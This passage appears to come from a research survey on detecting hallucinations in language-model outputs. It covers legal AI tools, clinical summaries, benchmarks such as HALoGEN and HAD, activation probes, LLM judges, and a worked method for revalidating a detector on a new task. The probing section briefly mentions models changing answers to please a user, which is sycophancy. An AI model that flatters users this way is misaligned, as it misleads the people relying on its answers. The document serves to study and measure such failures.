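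Other errors came from confusing the people in a case. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research wrote that a court had recognised players' rights to what they created in the online game *Second Life*. The court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's owner. This is an entity error in the FRANK typology, but here it presents one side's statement as law.

An answer can also mislead by omission. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a case about it, without mentioning that the court in that case had struck the law down. Reiter would count any statement that leads the reader to a false belief as a hallucination, even if it is literally true.

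The legal scheme doesn't cover every omission, however. An answer counts as correct if what it says is right, even if it doesn't fully address the question. A memo that left out a controlling case could therefore pass if its statements were true and well supported.

#### Results and objections

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick questions the tools were known to fail. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or date. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024. The last column of the table shows hallucinated answers as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers combined, leaving out incomplete ones.

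| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in one column and as unreliable as Westlaw's tool in the other, because it so often failed to give a complete answer. The rates also depend on answer length, because one false statement made a whole answer count as a hallucination. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

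The first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool, which Thomson Reuters also owns. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, the company objected that this was the wrong product, because Ask Practical Law AI searches only the company's own practice guides and its designers meant it to decline other questions. This is a good explanation for the 62% of answers that were incomplete, but not for the 17% that were hallucinated. The company recommended the Westlaw tool instead and said it was confident of positive results. The researchers, who say Thomson Reuters had refused them access three times, then tested that tool. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the Westlaw tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

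Thomson Reuters also wanted tests to use realistic questions. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose hard questions and that their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in daily use. A hard test is fair here because they were testing the vendors' claim to have solved the problem.

A third objection concerned definitions. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters wanted researchers to agree benchmarks and definitions with people in the industry. The vendors themselves had used the word "hallucination" in different ways. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which is accurate only if it means the links lead to real documents. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) still publicised the finding that its tool was accurate more than three times as often as Thomson Reuters'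 Ask Practical Law AI.

These rates are now old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study doesn't cover LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026, in *US v. Farris*, a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, but one brief isn't enough to estimate an error rate for the newer products.

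#### Causes of legal errors

Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved and judged what had contributed to the error. Some errors had several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
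| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These causes point to different repairs. Better search would probably help Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw's tool often found useful documents and then misread them. The second cause has no equivalent in ordinary summarisation, where the evaluator assumes the source is the right one. The tools don't show exactly which passages the model received, so the causes are informed guesses.

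### Experts as the ground truth

In both fields, a trained person makes the final decision about an error. Those decisions are only as reliable as the agreement between experts, which differed sharply between the studies.

In the legal study, a fourth labeller graded 48 answers using only the written rules, without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 85% of answers, with a kappa of 0.77, which is good agreement, although the sample was small.

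The radiology study gives much weaker support for its labels. Two trainee radiologists rated 105 summaries, and Paschali and colleagues measured their agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. The scores were 0.54 for factual agreement, 0.50 for certainty and 0.46 for hallucination. These are close to chance, although the researchers call the overall agreement moderate. If two people each answer "yes" 80% of the time at random, the expected F1 is about 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", which averages 0.50. The radiologists agreed clearly better than chance only on whether a summary reflected the edits (0.61 on a three-point scale, where chance is about 0.33), and for that question they had a list of the changed words.

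The radiologists did not agree well with each other, and the judge, GPT-5, agreed with them to about the same extent. This agreement is therefore weak evidence that the hallucination rates GPT-5 measured are right, though the differences between models may still be meaningful.

The fields probably differ partly because their questions do. A lawyer can open a cited case and see what the court decided. It is harder to tell whether a plain-language explanation adds something to a radiology report, especially if the model has only explained a medical term. Legal questions can also be unclear. The law may be unsettled, and an overturned case can still be a useful starting point for research, even though Magesh and colleagues count it as misgrounded.

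In other medical studies, we don't know how often the experts agreed. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors check each note but don't give an agreement figure in their article. Dua and colleagues had five clinicians check their automatic labels, but each clinician saw a different patient, so nobody could compare their verdicts on the same patient.

A doctor's note is also a doubtful answer key, even if doctors are the best people to judge which errors matter. Doctors' discharge summaries left out thousands of supported facts that the models' summaries included, and some of those facts may have been useful. In one experiment by Asgari and colleagues, clinicians' own notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's, though fewer omissions.

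| | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| New vocabulary | Omission, invented cause, changed certainty, severity | Misgrounded, ungrounded, inapplicable authority |
| Evidence | The consultation, notes, test results and decisions not yet written down | The law in force, including later decisions that overturn a source |
| Who can judge | Clinicians, sometimes in the relevant specialty | People with legal training |
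| Expert agreement | Near chance on three of four radiology scores | Kappa of 0.77 on 48 answers |
| Cost of a missed error | Wrong or delayed treatment, or needless worry | Bad advice, or penalties for a lawyer who files it in court |

### Which summarisation methods survived?

Splitting a text into claims and comparing each one with a source still works in medicine. The five clinicians in the discharge study agreed with 19 of 20 automatic verdicts on whether the notes supported a fact, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 88% of 797 verdicts. The clinicians' sample was tiny and contained equal numbers of supported and unsupported facts, so it doesn't show how accurate the verdicts are on ordinary summaries. Even so, the procedure seems to have transferred better than the score evaluators usually calculate from it, because a low share of supported claims may mean either that a model invented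 facts or that a doctor made the decisions a discharge summary is supposed to contain.

In law, evaluators still need to compare each claim with its cited source, which would catch the *Miranda* citation. They must also check that the source is still good law and applies in the relevant jurisdiction. A program could look up some of this, such as whether a court has overturned a case. But Magesh and colleagues graded every answer by hand because they thought it unsuitable for AI tools to check their own legal work.

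In these studies, older error names such as "contradiction", "addition" and "wrong entity" still describe what went wrong in the text, but they don't show how serious the error is. The false report about the patient's vomiting would get the same name as the one about his wife's, and a misattributed remark would get the same name as a misattributed ruling.

Explanations of the causes transferred least well. A popular remedy for unsupported claims is to have the model list the facts before it writes. When Asgari and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, compared with an earlier set of instructions, major hallucinations across 25 notes rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47.

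## Does any diagnostic work across tasks without being rebuilt?

Adapting a diagnostic to a new task takes expert time, so researchers have looked for one that works on every task. They have tried asking the same kind of questions about any pair of texts, training one detector on many tasks, reading signals inside a model, and having a general-purpose language model make the judgment.

### The Cross-Examination Framework

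Raha, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Examination Framework*, describe a method that they call task-agnostic. It extends the question-answering metrics for summaries and has three steps:

1. A language model reads the source and writes ten yes-or-no questions whose answer, according to the source, is yes. It then does the same for the output.
2. The model answers the source questions by reading only the output, and the output questions by reading only the source. It can reply "yes", "no" or "I don't know".
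3. A program converts the replies into three scores out of 100.

The formulas are:

coverage = 100 − percentage of "I don't know" replies to the source questions

conformity = 100 − percentage of "no" replies to the source questions

consistency = 100 − percentage of "I don't know" replies to the output questions

Low coverage suggests omissions, low conformity suggests contradictions and low consistency suggests additions. For example, if a summary of the earlier Mill Bridge story mentions a £2 million repair bill, one question might be "Will the repairs cost £2 million?" The article gives no figure, so the answer is "I don't know" and consistency falls.

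A "no" reply to an output question doesn't affect any of the three scores. This matters in one of the paper's examples, where a French translation of an article about bats called them mice. When the model read the original, it answered "yes" to three of the ten questions written from the translation, "no" to three and "I don't know" to four. The formula gives a consistency of 60, but Raha and colleagues report 30, apparently because they counted the "no" replies as failures too. Conformity was a perfect 100 because the model still answered "yes" to questions about bats when it read the translation about mice.

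#### How well it finds errors

Raha and colleagues tested the method on translations, news summaries and clinical notes. For the summaries, they checked whether a failed question pointed to the same problem as an error people had labelled in FRANK.

| FRANK error type | Errors caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | 35 of 38 | 92.1% |
| Out-of-article | 33 of 38 | 86.8% |
| Entity | 144 of 167 | 86.2% |
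| Circumstance | 28 of 33 | 84.8% |
| Discourse link | 7 of 17 | 41.2% |
| Coreference | 29 of 85 | 34.1% |
| Grammatical | 17 of 64 | 26.6% |

FRANK's human annotators also tended to overlook coreference errors. The model may miss them too, by resolving "she" to the right person and writing a question that the article answers correctly.

In English-to-Japanese translations, the method caught 78% of the errors that changed the meaning and 23% of the others, which mostly concerned grammar and style. The judge model, DeepSeek-V3, also decided whether its own failed questions matched the human labels, so lenient matching would inflate these percentages. Raha and colleagues don't say who or what did the matching for the summaries. They also don't report how many failed questions matched no human error, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

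The method was not compared with human-labelled errors for the clinical notes. DeepSeek-V3 usually agreed with four other language models on those notes, which is evidence of the method's reliability but not its validity.

All three tasks restate a source, so they don't test the method on a different kind of ground truth. Even among these tasks, the same score can mean different things. The summaries had coverage of 42–59, which is reasonable because a summary should leave things out. Those scores would be very poor for a translation. Azure Translate scored at least 97 in all four main languages.

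The procedure also had to change for some languages. Judge models disagreed on questions about Tigrinya translations nearly eight times as often as on questions about Japanese ones. Raha and colleagues therefore converted each translation back into English and compared the result with the original, so a mistake in the second translation can look like a mistake in the first.

### A different verifier for each task

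In HALoGEN, Ravichander and colleagues kept one scoring formula but chose a separate unit of judgement and verifier for each of nine tasks. For a single response, the formula is:

f = unsupported units / all units

The hallucination score is the average of f over the responses in which the model didn't decline to answer. If one program imports four packages and one of them doesn't exist, f is 0.25. If a second program imports two real packages, its f is 0 and the average is 0.125.

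The table includes scores for GPT-4, one of the 14 models in the study. All 14 are now old, so their scores are useful for understanding the diagnostic but not for judging current models.

| Task | Unit | Verifier | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a news article | Claim | GPT-3.5, reading the article | 3% |
| Simplify a text | Claim | GPT-3.5, reading the text | 5% |
| Write a program | Imported package | Python's package registry | 4% |
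| Write a biography | Claim | FActScore, an existing claim checker | 13% |
| Answer yes or no and justify it | The yes or no | A program with the correct answer | 86% |
| Count and list items | Listed item | A fixed list | 63% |
| Find references for a false claim | Title of the reference | Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers | 33% |
| List more items than exist | Listed item | A program | 65% |
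| Describe a meeting that couldn't have happened | Whole response | Llama 2 70B | 100% |

The percentages are calculated the same way but measure different things. In the yes-or-no task, the correct answer was always "yes" for questions about whether a number is prime and always "no" for questions about senators and flight connections. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so GPT-4's 86% reflects a strong tendency to answer these questions incorrectly. For the impossible meetings, every response that doesn't decline counts as a hallucination, so the score is 100% by definition. A more useful figure for that task is how often a model answers instead of declining, which GPT-4 almost never did.

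Ravichander and colleagues addressed this with a second measure, the utility score. On tasks that a model should answer, a response scores 1 − f and a refusal scores 0. On the last three tasks in the table, a refusal scores 1 and any other response scores 0.

People also checked 100 units from each of three verifiers that use language models. They agreed with the verifier on 91% of units for summaries, 92% for simplified texts and 83% for the impossible meetings. Agreement was good, but the verifier's error rate on summaries was about three times GPT-4's apparent hallucination rate, so small differences between the best models could come from the verifier.

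When Ravichander and colleagues ranked the 14 models by utility, the rankings for summarisation and simplification were very similar, but no task predicted the rankings on all the others. Alpaca 7B, for example, invented no packages, while 70% of the claims in its summaries were unsupported. (Its programs often weren't useful either, which the package check couldn't detect.)

The causes of the errors also varied. Ravichander and colleagues searched large public text collections that resemble the models' training data. Of the 29 different packages that Llama 3 70B invented, 21 appeared in these collections, sometimes as the name of a file in somebody's project. When models were wrong about where US senators had studied, the correct fact was often in the collections. Cleaning the training data might therefore reduce the package errors but probably wouldn't help much with the errors about senators.

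An earlier system, FacTool (Chern and colleagues, 2023), followed a similar plan. It used web search to check factual answers, ran Python to check code and arithmetic, and looked up references in Google Scholar. In both projects, the researchers reused the general plan of splitting an output into units and checking each one, but they had to rebuild the checkers for different tasks.

### Detectors trained on many tasks

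TRUE, a benchmark by Honovich and colleagues (2022), converts 11 existing datasets to a single yes-or-no format. The datasets cover summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases, and both entailment and question-answering metrics did well on them. But every example tests whether one text supports another, so success on TRUE is little evidence that a metric would work on closed-book answers or programs.

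Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, also included tasks without a source. They defined 11 types of error, such as contradicting the input, omitting information, getting a fact wrong and inventing an entity. They decided which types could apply to each task, so an unsupported addition is an error in a summary but not in a story. They then used GPT-4o to insert errors into correct outputs from about ten kinds of task, including summaries, question answering, dialogue, poems and arithmetic problems. They trained several HAD models on about 90,000 examples to classify, locate and correct errors.

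The 14-billion-parameter HAD model distinguished faulty outputs from correct ones with 89% accuracy, compared with 63% for GPT-4o, but the test set was made in the same way as HAD's training data, which gave HAD an advantage. HAD was weakest on facts, with an F1 of 0.27 for identifying misinterpreted ones. This rose to 0.52 when the researchers supplied a relevant Wikipedia paragraph.

Xu and colleagues also tested HAD on outside datasets. The first three columns of results show accuracy on parts of HaluEval, and the last shows balanced accuracy on FaithBench, whose errors arose naturally. Guessing would score about 50% in every column.

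| Detector | Built for | Dialogue | Questions | Summaries | FaithBench summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LYNX 8B | Questions about documents | 60% | 86% | 68% | 57% |
| ANAH-v2 | Questions | 57% | 81% | 57% | 51% |
| HAD-14B | Many tasks | 82% | 87% | 81% | 52% |
| HAD-14B, yes-or-no version | Many tasks | 82% | 92% | 85% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | General use | 74% | 86% | 71% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General use | 78% | 51% | 72% | 53% |

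The two detectors built for question answering did much worse on dialogue and summaries. Some of that drop may come from differences in set-up. Their question-answering scores come from their developers' own papers, and for dialogue, Xu and colleagues left blank the field that normally contains LYNX's source text.

HAD's results were more even, but its training had already included dialogue, questions and summaries. These tests show that it can handle new datasets, but they don't test whether it can handle new tasks. Its advantage also nearly disappeared on FaithBench. HAD may have learned to recognize the errors a model makes when researchers ask it to write false outputs, since most of the errors in both HaluEval and HAD's training data were produced that way. But FaithBench is also deliberately hard, and no detector in the table did well on it.

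Researchers can check whether a detector works on an unseen task by training it on all tasks but one, then testing it on the remaining task. The clearest experiment of this kind concerns signals inside the model.

### Probes inside the model

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether an answer is wrong. If wrong answers produced the same pattern in the activations on every task, one probe could detect them on all tasks without a source document or reference answer.

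*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) trained probes on four small models and ten datasets. The datasets included trivia, arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and film reviews, but no summaries. The probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long reply about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B's answers to trivia questions, probing those tokens instead of the last one raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85.

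Most probes also had an AUROC above 0.5 on datasets they hadn't been trained on, but none could score below 0.5, because Orgad and colleagues replaced any lower value with its mirror image, so that 0.3 became 0.7. This makes sense for finding a signal that reverses between tasks. On new datasets, the probes rarely did better than a simple method that uses the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. They did so mainly when the training and test datasets required similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

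*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on unseen tasks, using seven datasets that covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. For each dataset, a probe trained on the other six did substantially worse than one trained on that dataset directly.

They suggest that correctness has a different direction in the model's activations for each task. A linear probe is a list of weights, so we can treat it as an arrow and measure how similar two probes are by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal). Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, an angle of more than 60°, so "orthogonal" in the title is somewhat too strong. The cosine also explained only about 35% of the variation in how much accuracy the probes lost. In *Correctness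 Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied two small models and found angles closer to 90° between the directions for science questions, school biology and questions that invite common misconceptions.

#### Is there a general direction as well?

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a general signal can exist even when transfer fails, because training on one task may not find it. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes transferred well between these. The probes failed almost completely, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to please a user or when the user had asked it to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists.

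That result doesn't contradict the experiment by Azizian and colleagues, because the combined probe was trained on examples of every kind it was tested on. Nobody could have found its direction from the five kinds of statement alone.

Ying and colleagues also show that the ordinary cosine can be misleading. Activations vary a lot in some dimensions and hardly at all in others, and a difference between two probes matters little in a dimension where the data barely vary. They therefore weight each dimension by using Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

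similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Suppose probe a has weights (1, 3) and probe b has weights (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. If the two dimensions of the data are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1, the similarity weighted by the data's covariance is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or about 0.83. The two probes would usually rank answers in much the same order. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. However, an evaluator would still need to label data from a new task, because the measure requires a probe trained on that task.

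Changing the language may also affect whether a diagnostic transfers. *CrossHallu* (2026) moved detectors between English and Arabic question answering in six models, and the transfer worked for only some of the models.

#### Probing a different model

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained their probe on the activations of an "observer", a separate model that reads the source, the question and the finished response. The probe can therefore check text from a commercial model whose own activations are not public.

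The probe was trained on 15,090 human-labelled responses from RAGTruth. With four different observers, its AUROC was 0.86–0.87 on question answering, 0.86–0.88 on descriptions of structured data and 0.77–0.84 on summaries. The same probe worked on text by six models, and leaving one of those models out of the training data lowered the AUROC by only about 0.02. This is good evidence that the probe transfers between the models that wrote the text, but it isn't evidence that the probe transfers between tasks, because all three tasks were in the training data and each provides a source text.

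Rathmayr and colleagues also measured how well response length predicts errors. The AUROC was 0.71 for question answering but 0.52, about chance, for summaries, so a detector that flags long answers as likely errors would gain almost nothing from length on summaries.

### Geometric signals

Some detectors avoid training by measuring the shape of a model's activations. One measure, the hidden score, treats a response's tokens as points in space and calculates how widely they spread. Another, the attention score, measures how heavily the model weights each token when processing that same token. Higher scores are supposed to indicate hallucination.

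In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested these measures on Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions with numerical answers, such as "What is 46 × 53?", and made wrong answers by changing the number. The table shows the AUROC for the largest changes.

| Questions | Hidden score | Attention score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.86 |
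| Dates in history | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Counting words | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| All three together | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The attention score did worse on the combined set than on any single subject because typical scores differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. In an invented example, a correct multiplication scores 1 and a wrong one scores 2, while a correct date scores 5 and a wrong one scores 6. The score separates right from wrong answers perfectly within each subject, but the correct date scores higher than the wrong multiplication, so the combined AUROC is 0.75.

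Yeats and colleagues found a remedy. They changed the number in each answer by a small amount, calculated the score for each altered version, and compared the original with those:

normalised score = (original score − mean of altered scores) / standard deviation of altered scores

Even for the smallest errors, this raised the hidden score's AUROC on the combined set from 0.56 to 0.96. The experiment was very controlled. It used fixed sentence patterns, and each result came from the model's best-performing layer. The remedy also depends on being able to write near misses. Adding 1 or 2 to a date is easy, but someone would have to decide what counts as a near miss for a clinical note or a program.

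The measures also detected different kinds of fault. Responses that repeatedly contradicted themselves had lower hidden scores than correct responses, so the AUROC was close to zero. A third measure, matrix entropy, detected those responses almost perfectly.

### Rare words

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, need neither activations nor a source document. Their method looks for words that are much more prominent in an output than in ordinary text:

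rank deviation = log₂(rank in Wikipedia / rank in the output)

If "phosphorylation" is the 45,000th most common word in Wikipedia and the third most common in a short paragraph, its rank deviation is log₂(15,000), or about 14. The full method can combine word ranks with the probability a language model gives each word. It is extremely fast, which is its main attraction for the researchers, who work at an AI company.

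On FRANK's news summaries, the method had an AUROC of 0.585. It did best on out-of-article errors (0.646), which often introduce an unusual name. It gave no useful signal for coreference errors, because a misplaced pronoun such as "she" is a very common word. On HaluEval's summaries, where the errors are mostly paraphrases in ordinary vocabulary, it performed at chance.

On HaluEval's questions, answer length alone separated correct from false answers with an AUROC of 0.965, because correct answers are usually a few words and false ones are full sentences. The method added nothing beyond length. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin accept these limits and recommend the method only as a quick first filter.

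Even the pattern across error types is uncertain. In a comparison of several versions of the method under the same conditions, the version using only word ranks scored 0.559 on out-of-article errors and 0.604 on relation errors, so out-of-article errors were no longer the easiest to detect.

### General-purpose judges

A general-purpose language model can judge any output it can read, and an evaluator can adapt it to a new task by changing the prompt. JUDGE-BENCH (Bavaresco and colleagues, 2024) compared judgements from 11 models with human judgements on 20 datasets. Agreement varied widely between datasets, and also depended on which quality the models were rating and whether a person or a model had written the text. Bavaresco and colleagues concluded that evaluators should validate a judge on each task before relying on it.

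Later results support general judges more strongly. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o scored at least 71% on HaluEval's dialogues, questions and summaries without special training, while the detectors built for questions fell to 57–60% on dialogue. The studies by Farrag and by Valjakka and colleagues found that newer models also judged short functions and closed-book answers well, although these have quite different kinds of ground truth.

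Most of the other methods that cover several tasks also use judges. The Cross-Examination Framework uses one to write and answer its questions, and four of HALoGEN's nine verifiers depend on one. A better judge would therefore improve those methods too.

Small judges are much less reliable. Rathmayr and colleagues asked their four observer models directly whether each response contained anything unsupported. The models' answers had an AUROC of only 0.42–0.73, while a probe on the same models reached 0.88–0.89. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the strongest judges.

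A larger model can also fail on one task while doing well on others. DeepSeek-V3 did better than GPT-4o on HaluEval's dialogues and summaries but was right on only 51% of the questions, no better than guessing. Testing it on summaries alone would not have revealed this failure.

A judge also needs the right definition of an error, as GPT-5.4's false alarms on closed-book answers showed. The best recent results on code and questions come from separate studies with different models, prompts and labels, so they don't show that any single judge would keep its accuracy from one task to the next.

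## How is a diagnostic adapted and validated again for a new task?

No detector or judge has kept its accuracy on every task, so an evaluator has to adapt a diagnostic to each new task and test it there. The work has eight steps:

1. State the decision that the score will inform.
2. Name the ground truth.
3. Go through the old error types, keep, rename, split or drop each one, and add any that are missing.
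4. Choose the unit of judgement, the evidence and the rule for reaching a verdict.
5. Label a pilot sample openly, which means letting annotators record faults that aren't on the list.
6. Measure how well the annotators agree on each error type.
7. Test the detector against human labels from the new task.
8. Sort its misses and false alarms by type.

Suppose a bank has a detector that researchers validated on news summaries. The bank wants to use it on summaries of customer support chats.

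### The decision and the ground truth

The bank's use of the score determines which of the detector's mistakes matter. If staff will reread only the flagged summaries, sensitivity matters most and precision determines the workload. If the bank only wants a monthly error rate, it can tolerate many individual mistakes because it can correct the total statistically. If it wants to choose between two models, it needs to know whether the detector is equally accurate on both. The bank should also decide at this point whether some errors in the summaries, such as a wrong account number, count for more than others.

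The chat transcript shows what the customer and the bank's employee said, but not whether it was true. If a customer writes "I paid on Monday" and the summary reads "The customer paid on Monday", the bank has to decide whether the transcript or the payment record is the ground truth for that sentence.

### Sorting the old error types

Two papers show how the list of error types changes with the task. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ten error types for summaries of conversations. *ErrEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a list for question generation, in which a model must write a question that fits a given passage and answer. The table compares some of their choices with older lists for news summaries.

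| Choice | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The old definition still works | "Grammar error" in a generated question |
| Rename | The fault is the same but the old name would confuse people | "Out-of-article error" becomes "information not mentioned" in a generated question |
| Split | One name covers faults that need different responses | In a conversation summary, "out-of-article error" becomes "extrinsic conversation" (a remark nobody made) and "extrinsic context" (an explanation the model added) |
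| Drop | The fault can't occur, is very rare or overlaps with others | "Contradiction" in a conversation summary |
| Add | The old list has no name for the fault | "Viewpoint distortion" in a conversation summary, "off-target answer" for a generated question |

Ramnath and colleagues objected to the label "contradiction" because a summary with a wrong name or tense also contradicts the conversation, so annotators could choose either label. They also added five error types about speakers and turns, such as attributing a remark to the wrong person, reporting turns in the wrong order and leaving out a turn.

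Viewpoint distortion, another of these types, means presenting a speaker's claim as fact, as in the summary about the payment. It affected 21% of the 192 summaries they studied. They consider it acceptable when little is at stake but a problem in a conversation between a customer and a bank, so even the list of errors depends on the decision from the first step.

In question generation, an off-target answer error occurs when the model writes a question that doesn't match the intended answer, such as "When did the war end?" when the answer should be a person's name. The question may be grammatical and the passage may answer it, so a check designed for summaries would miss the error. This was the most common error in the 300 questions that Fu and colleagues labelled by hand. They also linked each error type to the qualities it affects. An off-target answer affects only the match between question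 and answer, while an incomplete question also affects fluency, clarity and whether anyone can answer it.

Labeling errors with types that suit the task can improve automatic scoring. When Fu and colleagues gave a small model, LLaMA-3 8B, the human error labels for each question, the average correlation between its ratings and people's ratings rose from 0.29 to 0.50. But a language model may not be able to assign the labels accurately itself. Given the error types without examples, GPT-4o assigned the wrong label 48% of the time, compared with 17.5% for a small classifier trained for this task. Fu and colleagues say that other tasks would need their own adaptation and validation.

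### Choosing the unit, evidence and rule

Even within summarisation, a change of subject can require a different structure. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* introduces MSumBench, a benchmark covering six kinds of document. One of its scores, completeness, is the share of a document's key facts that the summary contains, so someone has to decide which facts are key.

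The researchers drew up separate categories for each kind of document. For news they included public statements and future implications, and for conversations about travel bookings they included prices, times and confirmations. They then compared the resulting lists with lists from a generic method.

| Documents | Facts on the tailored list that were new | Facts on the generic list that were removed |
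|---|---|---|
| Medical literature | 41.9% | 24.9% |
| Government reports | 39.2% | 23.1% |
| News | 36.4% | 14.0% |
| Interviews | 29.4% | 16.7% |
| Meetings | 27.8% | 17.4% |
| Bookings | 20.8% | 4.8% |
| All | 32.6% | 16.8% |

Changes of this size can alter a score considerably. Suppose a generic list has ten facts and a summary contains seven of them, so its completeness is 70%. If a tailored list removes two of those seven and adds four facts that the summary lacks, the summary contains five of 12 facts and its completeness falls to 42%.

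Two experts compared the lists without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the tailored ones about three quarters of the time overall, and 90% of the time for medical literature. However, the categories came from existing summaries rather than from doctors or other specialists. The paper also acknowledges that readers of the same medical article may want different facts, such as how the disease is treated or how common it is.

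For the bank, a sensible unit might be one statement in the summary. The evidence would be the whole transcript, because a customer may correct an earlier remark. The rule could be that a statement passes only if the transcript supports both its content and its attribution to a speaker. To detect omissions, the bank would also need a list of facts every summary must contain, such as the customer's request and anything the bank promised.

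### Labelling a pilot sample

If annotators can only choose from the old categories, they will misclassify new faults or miss them. They should therefore describe each fault in their own words before anyone assigns it to a category.

The annotators shouldn't see the detector's verdict. In UniSumEval, an earlier benchmark, annotators saw a language model's verdict on each sentence. When experts rechecked a sample, 95% of the annotators' wrong labels matched the model's verdict. MSumBench instead showed annotators arguments for and against each sentence, along with a tentative verdict. Their labels had a balanced accuracy of 93% against the experts' labels, compared with 80% for UniSumEval. The two benchmarks contain different summaries, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

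If annotators copy a detector's mistakes, the detector will seem more accurate than it is. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended products and films exist in a catalogue, acknowledges this weakness in its labels, because the labelling form showed annotators the judge's verdict.

Annotators can agree well on one error type and hardly at all on another, so the evaluator should measure agreement for each. In this invented example, two people label 200 chat summaries:

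| Error type | Marked by each person | Marked by both | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | 20 | 16 | 96% | 0.78 |
| Viewpoint distortion | 40 | 12 | 72% | 0.13 |

The raw agreement of 72% is only slightly above the 68% expected by chance. The bank should discuss the disputed cases, rewrite the definition of viewpoint distortion and have people label a new batch. If agreement is still poor, a detector can't be tested meaningfully on that type. Ramnath and colleagues had two annotators for every error but give no agreement figure, so we can't tell from their paper whether people apply the new types consistently.

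Annotator agreement also needs to be measured again when only the subject of the documents changes. In MSumBench, annotators used the same definitions of factual errors for every kind of document, but their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.67 for news and 0.46 for medical literature.

### Testing the detector on the new task

Suppose 20% of the news summaries contained errors, and the detector had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The table shows what would happen on the bank's chats, where 5% of summaries contain errors.

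| Setting | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Summaries flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 20% | 80% | 90% | 24% | 67% |
| Chats, same accuracy | 5% | 80% | 90% | 13.5% | 30% |
| Chats, lower specificity | 5% | 80% | 80% | 23% | 17% |

The lower base rate alone reduces the share of correct flags from 67% to 30%. If informal language in the chats also lowers the specificity to 80%, the share falls to about 17%. Staff who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the flags.

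#### How many labels?

The bank can find out which row applies only by labelling its own summaries. For a share p, the number of labels needed to estimate it to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

The bank needs about 246 correct summaries (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025) to measure a specificity of about 0.80 to within 0.05. These are easy to find when 95% of summaries are correct.

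Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires real errors. At a base rate of 5%, the bank would have to label about 2,000 random summaries to find 100 errors. Even then, a sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Finding 246 errors would take about 4,900 summaries.

#### Stratified sampling

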